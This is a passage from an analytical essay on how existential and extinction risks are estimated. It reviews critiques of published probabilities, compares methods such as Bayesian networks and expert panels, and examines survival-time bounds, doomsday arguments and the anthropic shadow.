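Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk, criticise the whole field in "Democratising Risk", a chapter of Beard and Hobson's *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). They grant that Ord's estimate of one in six has succeeded as publicity, but they don't see how anyone could check it, and they doubt his method justifies the scientific credibility that lay readers attach to a number.

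One problem is that people disagree about what humanity's potential is, and so about what would count as losing it. Cremer and Kemp point out that if humanity lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without much new technology, Bostrom's definition would class this as an existential catastrophe, though many people would call it a success. A percentage for existential catastrophe therefore includes a judgement that readers can't see about which futures are worth having. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the risk of extinction separately from the ethics.

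Cremer and Kemp also think the field rewards speculation. Researchers tend to ask whether a hazard could kill everyone by itself. The evidence about climate change makes it hard to tell a simple story in which it does, but nobody can yet rule out the imagined ways in which AI might, so AI gets priority. They would instead ask how much a hazard adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, given how vulnerable society already is. This is a better question, but answering it still requires judging likelihoods, and they don't explain how to do that without the guesswork they object to.

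Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Cremer and Kemp worry about what governments will do in the name of safety. The United States, for example, passed the Patriot Act, which included sweeping powers of detention, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to review proposals for reducing risk, since those citizens will bear the consequences. Both pairs distrust the same numbers but favour nearly opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting AI development, while Cremer and Kemp complain that the field dismisses bans and moratoriums on dangerous technology too quickly.

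titotal gives the harshest verdict, that the estimates are uninformative and "more likely to confuse than to elucidate". In one survey, AI experts put the chance of extinction within five years anywhere from one in 100 billion to one in ten. Narayanan and Kapoor have an example of the confusion. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist because she put the risk from AI at only 15%. Ord wanted numbers because readers interpret "highly unlikely" in different ways, but they evidently interpret 15% in different ways too.

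Even so, anyone who hears Khan's figure knows she is far more worried than her word "optimist" suggests. titotal also goes too far in calling the estimates uninformative. A range from one in 100 billion to one in ten is useless for setting a budget, but an official can learn from it that the experts disagree and that none of them can speak for the rest.

### If nobody knows the risk

Readers of Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is low. Yet the essay concludes that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which is also a claim about probabilities without a reference class to support it. Narayanan and Kapoor also remark that Khan's 15% is about a thousand times too high for an optimist, which puts their threshold for optimism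 at about 0.015%. Hickman asks how much restrictions would increase the risk, and which range Narayanan and Kapoor mean when they recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates".

They can partly answer this, because they favour measures that would be worth taking even if the risk were negligible. One reader asked whether those measures would also be adequate if the risk were high, and some may be. But another reader pointed out that preparing for one future can make things worse in another, and an official who has to choose which future to prepare for is relying on some view of which is more likely.

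A third reader changed the alien example so that a very reliable source tells us aliens will arrive in twenty years, but nothing else about them. We would have no reference class for their behaviour and hardly any theory of it, but we would still want governments to prepare. The example shows that lacking a reference class is no reason to be calm. However, it assumes that the aliens will arrive, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that we can estimate the chance of superintelligent AI arriving at all.

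### The missing baseline

Policymakers need to know how much a policy would change the risk, so they need an estimate of the risk without it. One comment on the essay explains why this is harder for AI than for other hazards. With asteroids, we can leave human action out and estimate the chance of a hit. If we assumed that people would deflect any asteroid, our estimate of the risk would be close to zero, and we might wrongly conclude that we needn't prepare to deflect one. With climate change, we can describe a world in which nobody cuts emissions for the sake of the climate.

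AI has no such baseline, because without human action there is no AI and so no risk. The commenter also considers it unrealistic to imagine companies making AI more capable without making it more controllable, since customers want products that follow instructions. The commenter concludes that probabilities of extinction by AI are "entirely useless" for policy.

That claim is too strong. Another reader replied that commercial motives provide only a limited guarantee, since a factory farmer wants live cows but may still treat them badly. Policymakers can also compare the risk with and without a particular law, so they don't need to imagine a world with no precautions.

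Published estimates hardly ever compare the risk with and without a particular policy. Ord comes closest, with separate figures for a stronger human response and for business as usual, but that response isn't a particular law. Suppose a licensing scheme would lower the risk from 3% to 2.9%. Forecasters who disagree about the risk by a factor of 100 can't detect a change that small by subtracting one estimate from another. They would need direct evidence about what licensing does, and without it they couldn't be sure that the scheme would lower the risk at all.

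### Narayanan and Kapoor since 2025

In 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, which argues that people will keep control of AI as they have of earlier technologies. The Austin ML Journal Club's summary, also called *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), reports that they still think probabilities of AI risk lack the kind of foundation that actuarial data gives insurers. They now treat gathering evidence as a policy goal in itself.

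The essay also defines a "speculative risk" as one where we don't know whether the true risk is zero, but further research might tell us. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already either on course or not, and more measurements settled the question. If an analyst gives nuclear war a 10% chance over the next decade, most of the uncertainty is about events that haven't been decided yet, and more observation is unlikely to remove it. Nuclear war isn't a speculative risk by this definition, but Narayanan and Kapoor think a catastrophe caused by an AI acting against its makers' intentions is.

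The distinction helps in deciding whether to wait for more evidence. Astronomers had years to measure YR4 again. But if a government has to decide about AI before the research is finished, a 2% risk should count just as much whether it comes from ignorance or from a future that is not yet determined. YR4 is also an awkward example for critics of such numbers, because astronomers published a probability while still uncertain, though they had orbital measurements to support it. The essay also predicts that evidence is unlikely to settle the disagreement between people who fear superintelligence and people who don't, which is hard to reconcile with calling the risk one that research could resolve.

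In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which expects much faster progress, disputes the whole category of speculative risk. But in *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a joint piece with members of the rival camp, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report that the two sides substantially agree about the near future and policy priorities, though they disagree fundamentally about the long run.

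Narayanan and Kapoor's latest essay on the subject, from May 2026, sets out the downsides of extraordinary government intervention against new technologies, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They argue that governments need to get better at making policy, both for AI and for later technologies.

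## The case for better methods

Some risk analysts share Narayanan and Kapoor's low opinion of the published numbers, but blame the methods used to produce them. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, complained that none of the existing estimates of extinction risk came from a rigorous method suited to the task. Engineers, climate scientists and conservation biologists already have methods for judging rare or poorly understood dangers, and these analysts want researchers who study human extinction to use them.

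### From a hunch to an argument

Tonn and Stiefel compared seven methods of estimating the probability of human extinction. The simplest is to ask someone who has thought about extinction to estimate it. A more careful method is to split the risk into mutually exclusive threats, estimate the probability of each separately, and add up the results. A critic can then change one estimate without redoing the rest.

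In another method, evidential reasoning, the estimator judges each piece of evidence separately and may leave part of the probability uncommitted. Beard and colleagues imagine someone who thinks that humanity's ability to adapt to environmental change supports a 30% probability of surviving the next thousand years and a 10% probability of not surviving, with the other 60% uncommitted. A mathematical rule then combines several such judgements into an overall probability. Someone with no evidence could leave all 100% uncommitted, which avoids the contradiction in Alexander's rule that total ignorance means 50%.

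The remaining methods are using Bayesian networks, scanning research for anything that might contribute to extinction, imagining extinction scenarios and judging what share of possible futures they represent, and having a computer add up the risk along many possible paths.

Tonn and Stiefel judged the methods by nine criteria. Two concern the effort required, and others cover whether a method can model extinction itself, use scientific estimates of contributing events, show how it reaches its results, satisfy academics and policymakers, and make sense to laypeople. Only the last criterion concerns whether a method gets the right answer, and it has to rely on the method's accuracy on subjects other than extinction.

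Rowe and Beard (2018) report in *Probabilities, Methodologies and the Evidence Base in Existential Risk Assessments* that every method had strengths and weaknesses, and that Tonn and Stiefel did not rank them overall. Tonn and Stiefel recommended using all of them and showing the results to a panel of experts before asking for an overall judgement. Beard and colleagues object that this would blend very different approaches, lose some of their insights and take so many resources that researchers might not bother. But the panel would at least learn if two methods gave answers a thousand times apart.

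### Ten methods compared

Rowe and Beard's working paper was an early version of the 2020 review by Beard and colleagues. To find published estimates, Rowe and Beard searched a reading list by the security writer Bruce Schneier, the bibliography of Pamlin and Armstrong's 2015 report, and a semi-automated database of papers on existential risk. They then followed citations and asked colleagues. A search like this mostly finds what people in the field already read, so the results reflect their reading habits more than everything scientists know.

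Beard and colleagues rated ten methods on four criteria. Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence. Uncertainty covers whether the people making an estimate can state their doubts and correct their biases. Accessibility is how easily a small research group could use the method, and utility is how much the results would help people who make policy or set priorities. Beard and colleagues put an asterisk on ratings they were less sure of.

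| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract arguments, such as Gott's from the age of the species | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium* | Medium* |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium* |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
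| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |
| Surveys that weight some experts more | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert panels | High/medium | Medium* | Low | Medium* |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium* | Low |

Adapted large-scale models have the best ratings except on accessibility. Researchers have adapted models of influenza, the climate and the orbits of asteroids to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Most such models were not built for this purpose, so catastrophes appear only among their most extreme results, and scientists disagree about whether to treat those results as warnings or as faults in the model. The hazards these models cover also add little to Ord's total. The review found no comparable model for AI, and every source on AI relied at least partly on opinion.

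A toy model is a deliberately simple calculation, often based on past data. It is easy to use and follow, but not necessarily reliable. Two groups of researchers applied the same toy model to laboratory-made flu viruses and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million.

The ratings are also matters of opinion, and the authors call their assessment informal. In the 2018 version, Rowe and Beard rated extrapolation "high" for rigour, but two years later the rating was "low". Individual opinion fell from "high" to "very low" for handling uncertainty. The authors redefined the criteria between versions, which may explain some of the change, but the reasons behind the ratings deserve more attention than the ratings themselves.

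### Weak estimates that stay in use

Beard and colleagues found that people who study existential risk often repeat weak estimates when better ones exist. One widely cited estimate of how often supervolcanoes erupt is higher than most others, and many volcanologists consider it pessimistic. Several sources cite a 2006 paper by the statistician Robert Pisani for an estimate of extinction risk, but Pisani never published the paper and no copy is available online.

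Other estimates cause trouble when people use them for something their authors didn't intend. Rowe and Beard point out that an estimate may be meant to predict an event, to set priorities or just to get people to agree on a starting point. Martin Hellman, who studies the risk of nuclear war, put it at 10% over the next century. His figure covered only one route to war, a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962, and he kept it low partly to avoid sounding alarmist. A reader who sees only the 10% will probably take it for his best guess about nuclear war in general.

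Similarly, Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results of the Oxford survey with a grain of salt, but Pamlin and Armstrong used it as their only source for the probability of unknown future risks.

Beard and colleagues think concern for reputation is the main reason estimators don't admit uncertainty or explain their reasoning. Admitting uncertainty makes them look less credible, and explaining their reasoning makes it easier for others to find mistakes. Beard and colleagues want researchers to do both anyway, at least when writing for one another, and note that this would take little extra work.

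### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with probabilities attached. The modeller starts with the disaster and works backwards, drawing arrows to each event from anything that could contribute to it. The modeller then fills in a table for each event, showing how likely it is under every combination of its causes. A computer can use these tables to calculate the probability of the disaster and update it when new evidence arrives.

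Suppose a worldwide famine would require both a harvest failure and a breakdown in food aid. A great-power war would make both more likely. Suppose also that a modeller gives such a war a 10% chance this century. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | If there is a war | If there is no war |
|---|---|---|
| Harvest failure | 20% | 1% |
| Breakdown in food aid | 50% | 2% |

If war is the only thing linking the two failures, the probability of famine is

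(0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5) + (0.9 × 0.01 × 0.02) ≈ 1%

Someone who overlooked the link would multiply the overall chances of a harvest failure (2.9%) and a breakdown in food aid (6.8%) and get 0.2%, a fifth of the correct figure. This is a common danger with fault trees, an older tool from safety engineering that joins causes with "and" and "or". Beard and colleagues rate Bayesian networks higher partly because the networks handle such links much better.

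Analysts can also update the network with new evidence. If harvests fail, the probability of famine rises from 1% to 35%, because the failure is evidence of a war, which would also disrupt food aid.

The weakness is that somebody has to choose the numbers. If the modeller gives war a 1% chance instead of 10%, the probability of famine drops to 0.12%. Beard and colleagues warn that when evidence is scarce, the result depends heavily on such choices, and that a poor model can give decision-makers false confidence. When they wrote, nobody had used a Bayesian network to study existential risk directly, though a team had used one to model catastrophic floods in China.

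A network can help compare policies even when nobody trusts its estimate of the total risk. Suppose a grain reserve would halve the chance that food aid breaks down during a war. The reserve would cut the risk of famine by 49% if the chance of war is 10%, and by 42% if it is 1%. With good evidence about what reserves do, a modeller can be wrong about the chance of war by a factor of ten and still get the proportional reduction in risk roughly right.

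### Structured expert panels

RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. A panel of experts answers a set of questions, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. Experts with extreme answers have to justify them. Everyone then answers again, for two or more rounds, in the hope of converging on the right answer.

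The experts may converge for other reasons. Rowe and Beard mention the complaint that the technique penalises people with unusual views by giving them more work, and experts may also change their answers to fit in. The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate) therefore does not aim for consensus, so participants can learn from the discussion without having to agree. They defend their estimates to one another directly, then anonymously submit final estimates, which the organisers combine.

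The way an interviewer asks questions also affects the answers. In an unpublished study that Beard and colleagues describe, David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists whether a natural disease could kill a billion people. Many rejected the idea. Manheim then asked them for a fundamental reason it couldn't happen, and after that what such a disease would have to be like. All but one came to accept that it was possible. The one who didn't now gave a specific reason, that public health measures would always stop the disease in time.

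That reason is more useful than a bare "impossible" because other people can examine it. However, an interviewer who challenges experts who say "impossible" but not those who give high figures will tend to push the estimates up. A fair procedure would challenge both groups equally.

### Baum's reply

In 2020 Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) published a reply to the review. As he explains in GCRI's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, an existential catastrophe is any event whose severity passes some threshold, so its probability depends on where the threshold is. Beard and colleagues put it at the collapse of civilisation, while others put it at extinction. For a hazard such as nuclear war, the calculation is

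probability of existential catastrophe = probability of the war × probability that the war passes the threshold

The second factor is usually harder to estimate, because it depends on how well the survivors cope. In their report, Pamlin and Armstrong gave a 5% chance that nuclear war in the next hundred years would be bad enough to start a chain of events that could end in collapse, but only a 0.005% chance that it would kill everyone or cause a collapse without recovery. The choice of threshold changes their estimate by a factor of a thousand. Nobody knows how much destruction civilisation could recover from, so even people who agree on a definition may disagree about which wars would meet it.

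Baum also noticed that the methods rated highest for quality were the hardest to use. The table mostly supports this, though weighting some experts more than others is both difficult and poorly rated. Studies in other fields have found that such weighting works better than a simple average, but researchers choose the weights by testing experts on questions with known answers, and nobody knows which questions would reveal skill at predicting extinction.

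Baum thinks analysts should first ask whether a number would affect a decision, because good analysis is expensive. A precaution with no downside is worth taking however small the risk is, but few precautions have no downside. His more widely useful observation is that decision-makers are often less interested in the final number than in what they can learn from the analysis behind it, as with the grain reserve.

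Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, acknowledged a trade-off between rigour and ease of use but argued that the field could easily improve on both. Their original review had given some evidence for this, namely that a few hours' training teaches most people to judge how uncertain they are, and that a single hour on probability noticeably improves forecasts of world events. Like Cremer and Kemp, they noted that the term "existential catastrophe" can carry a value judgement, so choosing a severity threshold may not be purely technical.

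### Where the evidence runs out

In a 2025 review that still refers readers to Beard and colleagues for methods, ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that robust probabilities are hard to get because some dangers are extremely rare, some have no precedent, and others involve several interacting risks. Bayesian networks can help with interacting risks, and careful statistics can make the most of a short record of rare events. When a danger has no precedent, even the best-run panel has little to work with except its members' opinions.

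Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall ran a structured survey of experts on how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels, and found them "exceedingly uncertain" about the main question. According to Beard and colleagues, Bamber and Aspinall concluded that such procedures can measure uncertainty but not overcome it. Combining many opinions improves accuracy only if the people who hold them have some information about the truth. If no one knows whether people could control a superintelligent AI, asking experts again won't settle it. Discussion also did not lead the experts and superforecasters in the XPT to agree.

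Measuring the uncertainty is still worthwhile, because reporting a single number can hide how wide the plausible range is. Anthony Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to estimate the chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Their 90% confidence range ran from 0.001% to 7% a year. If the rate stayed constant, the chance of such a war within a century could be from 0.1% to more than 99.9%.

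Rowe and Beard worry that officials will see a range like this and ignore the risk, when the high upper end is a reason to take it seriously. The upper end is certainly a reason to do more research, but ranking hazards by it would favour the ones we understand least, since ignorance alone can widen a range. Their other suggestion, to report confidence separately from probability, is better. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate science for governments, states how likely something is and, separately, how confident its authors are in that judgement. An estimate for asteroids could then carry high confidence and one for AI low confidence, so readers would not treat the two as equally reliable.

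Researchers have recently begun to use these methods for AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for combining expert judgement with tests of AI systems, but warns that experts may give too much weight to a recent, widely reported failure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) combines the two approaches. The researchers ran Delphi panels of people and of language models, modeled the attacks with a Bayesian network, and compared the expected harm with and without AI. Criminals were attacking computers long before AI could help them, so the researchers could gather data on the risk without AI. Nobody has a similar record for estimating the risk of losing control of AI.

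## Whether the past can tell us the risk

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. Researchers have tried to estimate the risk of extinction from the length of that survival and from eruptions, epidemics and wars that killed only part of the population. The results are useful for natural hazards such as asteroids, but for hazards that people have created, they are either very imprecise or depend heavily on how the researcher sets up the calculation.

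### How long humanity has lasted

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, ask how high the natural risk of extinction could have been without making our survival an absurd piece of luck. They assume a constant yearly risk, μ, so the chance of surviving t years is

e^(−μt)

For small risks, this gives almost the same answer as (1 − r)^T. If the risk had been 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity would have had about a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about 10%. Using an older starting date for humanity gives a lower limit on the annual risk.

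| Starting point | Years survived | Yearly risk that makes survival a 10% event | Yearly risk that makes it a one-in-a-million event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

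The one-in-a-million figure in the table is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the yearly risk were 1 in 14,000. The chance that the risk really was 1 in 14,000 also depends on how plausible that seemed beforehand. Someone who starts with even odds between a yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 and practically no risk should still give the higher risk a 9% chance after learning that humanity has lasted 200,000 years. If the choice is instead between 1 in 14,000 and practically no risk, the chance of the higher risk falls to about one in a million. "An Upper Bound for the Background Rate of Human Extinction" accordingly concludes that the yearly risk is almost guaranteed to be below 1 in 14,000, but only likely to be below 1 in 87,000.

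The lowest limits in the table come from counting the whole genus, which is questionable because several human species died out during those two million years. The genus survived because others didn't, so its survival is weaker evidence of how long any one species is likely to last. One estimate from mammal fossils, 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, equals a risk of 1 in 560,000 a year. That is higher than the 1 in 870,000 limit for the genus but still far below 1 in 14,000, the limit that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues chiefly want to test. They add that people have a large population, a wide range and a varied diet, which protect a species from extinction.

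Even 1 in 14,000 a year is only about 0.7% a century, a small fraction of Ord's one in six. But the limits cover only risks that have stayed the same or fallen over human history. People in Ethiopia 200,000 years ago faced asteroids and volcanoes but not nuclear weapons, so their survival is no evidence about the risk of nuclear war. Counting from 1945 instead leaves only eighty years of survival, which at the 10% level rules out only yearly risks above about 2.9%. At 2.9% a year, humanity would have about a 6% chance of lasting another century.

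Some natural hazards may also have become more dangerous. Travellers now carry diseases between continents in a day, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that the limits are still useful, because for natural disease to pose a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction each year, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the natural risk by between 14 and 870, depending on the limit used. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports Baum's caution that this calculation leaves out how natural threats might interact with the fragility of modern civilisation. Early humans didn't depend on power grids or on grain from another continent, but they also had no vaccines or food stores on our scale, so it isn't obvious whether correcting for these differences should raise or lower the estimate.

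Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think human-made risks are probably larger than natural ones, but they have to speculate about the human-made ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would kill everybody, the risk of extinction that year was more than four times their 1 in 14,000 limit. But the one in a thousand figure is an assumption, and 1962 was not a typical year.

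### Guessing from our place in history

Survival time gives only an upper limit. In 1993 Gott went further and derived a probability from the age of the species alone. He assumed that we are living at a random moment in humanity's total lifespan. If so, there is a 95% chance that the moment falls after the first 2.5% of that lifespan and before the last 2.5%. At the 2.5% mark, 97.5% of the lifespan is still to come, which is 39 times as long as the past. At the 97.5% mark, only 2.5% is to come, which is 1/39 of the past. With 95% confidence, then,

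past ÷ 39 < future < past × 39

A species 200,000 years old should last another 5,100 to 7.8 million years. Gott bases his claim that humanity has less than a 2.5% chance of dying out within 5,100 years on the chance that we are already in the last 2.5% of our species' lifespan.

Under the same assumption, if something has lasted p years, the chance that it ends within the next f years is f ÷ (p + f). The answer depends on which thing's duration we choose to measure.

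| What we time | Rough age in years | 95% range for its future | Chance that it ends within a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2 million | 51,000 to 78 million years | 0.005% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million years | 0.05% |
| Life in cities | 5,000 | 130 to 195,000 years | 2% |
| The nuclear age | 80 | 2 to 3,100 years | 56% |

The rows describe different endings, since the nuclear age, for example, could end because governments disarm. But anyone who thinks that nuclear weapons changed humanity's prospects has a reason to start counting from 1945, and we can't use Gott's argument to decide whether to do so.

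The main objection is that the argument ignores everything else we know. Applied to a woman of 90, Gott's rule gives her an even chance of living to 180, which we know is wrong because we know how long people live. We know less about how long species last, but we have the fossil record, and we know that people have recently built weapons their ancestors lacked. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, an annotated reading list on the far future, calls Gott's version of the argument "rather fragile".

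Gott's formula also follows from the survival-time model if we assume that every yearly risk, however high, was equally plausible before we looked at the record. Hardly anyone believes that, and people who start from a different view of the likely risks will get a different answer from the same 200,000-year record.

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed a version that counts people instead of years. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose the total number who will ever live is either 200 billion, because humanity dies out soon, or 200 trillion, because it lasts a very long time. Carter and Leslie treat your place in the order of births as a random draw from the whole list. The chance of drawing any particular place is one in 200 billion on the short list and one in 200 trillion on the long one, so a place near the 100 billionth is 1,000 times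 as probable if humanity dies out soon.

By Bayes' theorem, learning your place should multiply the odds of early extinction by 1,000. Someone who began with a 1% chance of the smaller total would move to 91%, and someone who began with 0.1% would move to 50%. People can use the argument only to revise an estimate of extinction, so they need one to begin with. Leslie combined the argument with his own judgement of the dangers to reach his 30% over five centuries.

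Critics reply that your existence is evidence too. If 200 trillion people will live rather than 200 billion, there are 1,000 times as many chances for you to be one of them, so your existence should multiply the odds of the larger total by 1,000. Learning your place in the list then brings the odds back to where they started. Philosophers call this rule the self-indication assumption, and the *Resource Letter* lists a proof that it exactly cancels the doomsday shift.

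The rule also implies, strangely, that a theory on which the universe contains a trillion times as many observers would become a trillion times as probable before any astronomer had tested it. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), the source of Simpson's estimate of 0.2% a year, rejects the reply for a different reason, claiming that the cancellation fails once we account for how observers might be spread through the universe.

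Even without that dispute, someone has to decide who belongs on the list. If it includes Neanderthals, our place in it changes. If it includes only people who could understand the argument, it may have begun recently. If it leaves out descendants too changed for us to call human, it could end without anybody dying. *Apocalypse Now?* treats the choice as harmless as long as people choose without bias, but there is no agreed way to do that.

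Even when everyone agrees on the population, counting births instead of years greatly changes the estimate. At about 130 million births a year, another 13 billion people will be born in the next century. Gott's formula then gives a chance of 13 ÷ (100 + 13), or about 12%, that humanity ends within that century, compared with 0.05% when we count years. The gap arises because the population has grown so much that the next century may contain more than a tenth as many births as all of history before it. Beard and colleagues found published doomsday estimates as high as 20% for the next century. They think such arguments may help people choose a starting probability where there is little other evidence, but a method that can give either 0.05% or 12% for the same century doesn't narrow the choice much.

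*Doomsday rings twice* (Mogensen, 2019) considers a later version of the Carter–Leslie argument. Our generation seems to live at a crucial moment, and if humanity had a vast future, it would be surprising to find ourselves among the most important people who will ever exist, so the future may be short. Mogensen argues that this version avoids the crucial flaw in the original, but that we still don't have to accept its conclusion.

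### Whether survivors see a biased record

Geologists estimate how often huge eruptions happen from traces of past ones. But if one had killed everybody, there would be no geologists to find its traces. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes historical estimates of deadly natural hazards too low. This distortion is an observation selection effect, which arises because only survivors can observe the evidence.

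Suppose that a catastrophe has probability P in some past period, and that observers survive it with probability Q. The share of survivors who find the catastrophe in their past is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

Imagine 1,000 planets like ours, each with a 50% chance (P) of a catastrophe and a 10% chance (Q) that observers survive it if it happens. The catastrophe misses 500 planets, which all still have observers. It strikes the other 500 and leaves survivors on 50. Of the 550 planets with observers, only 50, or 9%, have the catastrophe in their records. Observers who took that share as the true probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the catastrophe becomes deadlier, and if nobody can survive it, no observers will have it in their records.

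Ćirković and colleagues think the effect matters when a hazard could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, when its frequency is quite uncertain, and when the evidence comes mainly from the Earth. Supervolcanoes fit this description best. Asteroids fit it less well because astronomers can count them with telescopes, and that count doesn't depend on whether one hit us.

The extreme case is a disaster that would destroy the planet. Some physicists have worried that a particle collider might trigger the decay of the vacuum, a collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at the speed of light. Piet Hut and Martin Rees replied in 1983 that cosmic rays have been producing more violent collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth. Ćirković and colleagues answer that we could only have found ourselves on a planet that had survived, however likely such a disaster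 was.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) look for evidence that avoids this problem. Most disasters of this kind would leave visible damage elsewhere, and astronomers can see that the other planets in the solar system are intact and that very old stars still shine. Vacuum decay would leave no such evidence, because we would see it only at the moment it killed us.

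For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom use the date at which the Earth formed. If vacuum decay often destroyed regions of space, few regions would last long enough to produce late planets, and most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom multiply the estimated rate of planet formation at each date by the chance that a region survives until then, and calculate how often an observer would live on a planet that formed as late as ours.

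They conclude with 99.9% confidence that such disasters strike a given place less than once every 1.1 billion years on average, and with 95% confidence that they strike less than once every 2.5 billion years. If nature produces dangerous collisions at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, the risk from colliders is below one in a trillion a year.

*Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that their general conclusion doesn't follow. The calculation assumes that a catastrophe can ruin a region before its planets have formed. Hostile robots colonising space, one of the dangers Tegmark and Bostrom mention, would presumably go to planets that already exist, so the date of the Earth's formation is no evidence about a danger like that. Vacuum decay, the most important case, does fit the assumption, so the objection doesn't apply to it. Tegmark and Bostrom also say that their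 limit doesn't cover nuclear war, engineered diseases or natural disasters that leave some life on the planet.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that most historical estimates don't need correcting. Thomas accepts that if we take our survival as given, a record with few catastrophes should make us suspect that the true rate is higher than the observed one. But Thomas argues that our survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and that the two effects cancel. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, also argued against the correction, though its writer was "extremely uncertain".

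Suppose geologists look back over ten equal periods and find an eruption in one of them. They know that any such eruption has a 90% chance of killing everybody, and they want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is 10% or 50%.

| Evidence | Chance it favours | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all ten periods | 10% | 154 to 1 |
| Given that it survived, it saw one eruption | 50% | 3.9 to 1 |
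| Both together | 10% | 40 to 1 |

One head in ten coin tosses would also favour a 10% chance of heads over a 50% chance by 40 to 1, so the geologists can treat their record like an ordinary run of coin tosses. Ćirković and colleagues are right that if the true chance is 50%, survivors will on average find eruptions in only about 9% of the periods. But their correction leaves out that a 50% chance would also make it very unlikely for anyone to survive ten periods.

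Thomas argues that we can learn from our survival even though nobody could have observed the alternative. In Thomas's example, a woman whose net has six-inch holes catches only long fish, so she learns nothing about small ones. But if someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. She couldn't have caught a small fish in either case, so the impossibility of catching one doesn't determine how much she learns. Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's eruptions without facing any risk of extinction. The Martian can clearly take the record at face value, and Thomas thinks an Earthling with the same information should reach the same estimate.

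This seems right to me for ordinary hazards, though people who refuse to treat their own existence as evidence will probably still resist it.

The dispute also affects the survival-time limits less than one might expect. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested them by assuming that after our species appeared, it had to develop something else, such as language or science, before anyone could study the record. If that step could happen at any time by chance, the limits change by less than a factor of two, however unlikely the step was. If extinction usually came within 1,000 years, the few species that developed science before dying out would mostly have done so within about 1,000 years, and would look back on a much shorter past than ours.

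The limits fail only if science almost never appears early. If science always took exactly 200,000 years to appear, every scientist would see a record of human survival at least that long, whatever the risk had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a fixed timetable implausible. Development clearly didn't follow one, because archaeologists have found art and advanced tools in parts of Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, over 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe.

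Other species provide a further check. Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago, and Ćirković and colleagues cite a theory that it left only about 1,000 people alive. If humans nearly died out and survived by luck, many other animals should show signs of the same disaster. But most other great apes don't appear to have suffered a sharp fall in numbers at that time, and archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption.

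### From small disasters to large ones

Records of small disasters can help us estimate the chance of large ones if we know how quickly disasters become rarer as they grow. We know this fairly well for asteroids. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give about one impact every 500,000 years for bodies at least 1 km wide and one every 6 million years for bodies at least 5 km wide, so impacts become 12 times rarer when the minimum width is five times larger. If this pattern continues, a body at least 10 km wide should hit about once every 17 million years.

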